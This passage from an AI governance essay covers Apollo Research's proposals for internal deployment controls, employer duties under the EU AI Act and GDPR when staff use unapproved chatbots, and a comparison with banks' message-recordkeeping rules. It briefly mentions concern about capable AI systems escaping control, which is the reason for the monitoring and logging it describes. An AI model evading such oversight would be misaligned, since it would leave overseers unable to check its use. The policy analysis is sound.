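Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had proposed filling these gaps internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal deployment. It also reviewed how other industries control dangerous products before sale, including biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that these controls often limit internal access and use.

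They recommend that AI companies write internal usage policies that say who may use each highly advanced system and under what conditions, with access tiered by need. A dedicated team would enforce the policies through technical monitoring and human review, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy a system internally. The company would also document each system's capabilities and safeguards before staff began to use it, and share the important parts with cleared employees and government agencies.

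The access tiers proposed by Stix and colleagues would make unsanctioned use easier to define, because an employee who ran a model outside her tier would plainly be breaking a rule. Enforcing that rule would require an audit trail of who had used which model and for what, which the company could build for its own models by recording requests at the server. The proposal does much less about an employee who opens a rival's chatbot on her phone, because Stix and colleagues were chiefly worried about a company's most capable systems escaping control. The tiers could also make the problem worse if access took weeks to arrive, since slow approval is one reason people turn to unapproved tools.

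### Employers under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

Ordinary employers have fewer duties under AI law. The EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the system's logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the insurance analyst used her personal ChatGPT account to help set a client's health premium, that would be the kind of use the Act classes as high-risk, but her employer would have no log to keep. Summarising a client's file would probably not count as high-risk.

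The Act as first adopted also requires organisations to ensure that staff who use AI on their behalf have sufficient AI literacy. It is debatable whether employees who use a forbidden tool do so on their employer's behalf, but training them is sensible anyway, since some unsanctioned use comes from people who don't know the rules. The 2026 amendments began with a European Commission proposal in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties and shift responsibility for promoting AI literacy from companies to governments. Neither change would close the gap that unsanctioned use leaves in the logs.

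The GDPR applies much more widely, although it is not an AI law. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for it, generally even when an employee handles it carelessly in the course of her work. The organisation may give the data to an outside processor only under a contract that sets out what the processor may do. It must generally keep a record of its processing, including the categories of recipient, and a client can ask which companies have received her data.

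The insurer can do none of this for a file it doesn't know the analyst has uploaded. It has no contract with OpenAI covering her personal account, its records are wrong, and it would in good faith give the client an incomplete answer. If the upload amounts to a personal data breach, the insurer usually has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the authority. Not knowing about the upload delays that deadline, but the insurer has still failed to protect the data.

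This makes the GDPR the closest equivalent to the banks' rule for most European employers, because it applies to the data regardless of which tool the worker chose. But it covers only personal data, and source code, engineering drawings and an agent's mistakes on a research cluster may involve none. It also restricts how closely an employer may monitor the people who send personal data to these tools, even though the employer is expected to know where that data goes.

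### Keeping every message or having a framework

Investigators can easily test whether a bank has complied with the recordkeeping rules by taking a business message from a trader's phone and looking for it in the firm's archive. If the message isn't there, the firm has broken the rule, even if the message was harmless and the firm didn't know about it. Under SB 53, an investigator who found an unlogged AI session would still have to determine whether the developer's framework covered that kind of use, whether the developer had followed the framework, and whether the session led to an incident that met the law's definition.

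Unlike the recordkeeping rules, the AI laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a complete archive of chats would not by itself make a model safe. A framework can focus on the most dangerous uses, whereas the rule for brokers treats a text about a billion-dollar merger much like one about a client's change of address. Mersinger's complaint that everything had become a business record would apply more strongly to AI, because a single agent can produce hundreds of entries an hour, most of them unimportant.

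A broker who emails a client a market summary that ChatGPT wrote has to keep the email. It is less clear whether the broker's prompt is also a communication that the firm must keep, because the rule was written when there was always a person at the other end. If the SEC narrows or removes the rule's phrase "business as such", it may also settle part of that question. Meanwhile, a firm that wants to be safe can treat prompts as records, but it would then have to download its logs from a service like ChatGPT Enterprise before they expire and store them for three years.

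As a compromise, the law could require AI developers to record all AI use on their most sensitive systems, such as research clusters and training code, and to test those records against a sample of what staff actually do. This would cover most of the danger while recording only a small part of all use. Anthropic has said that it wants to log all its critical development work, so a legal duty would mainly affect when it did so and who could check.

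The banks' experience suggests that a legal duty to keep records is not enough by itself. Brokers had been required to keep records since the 1930s, but for years their most senior staff ignored this duty when they used WhatsApp, while the archives looked complete. The practice came to light when somebody checked the phones.
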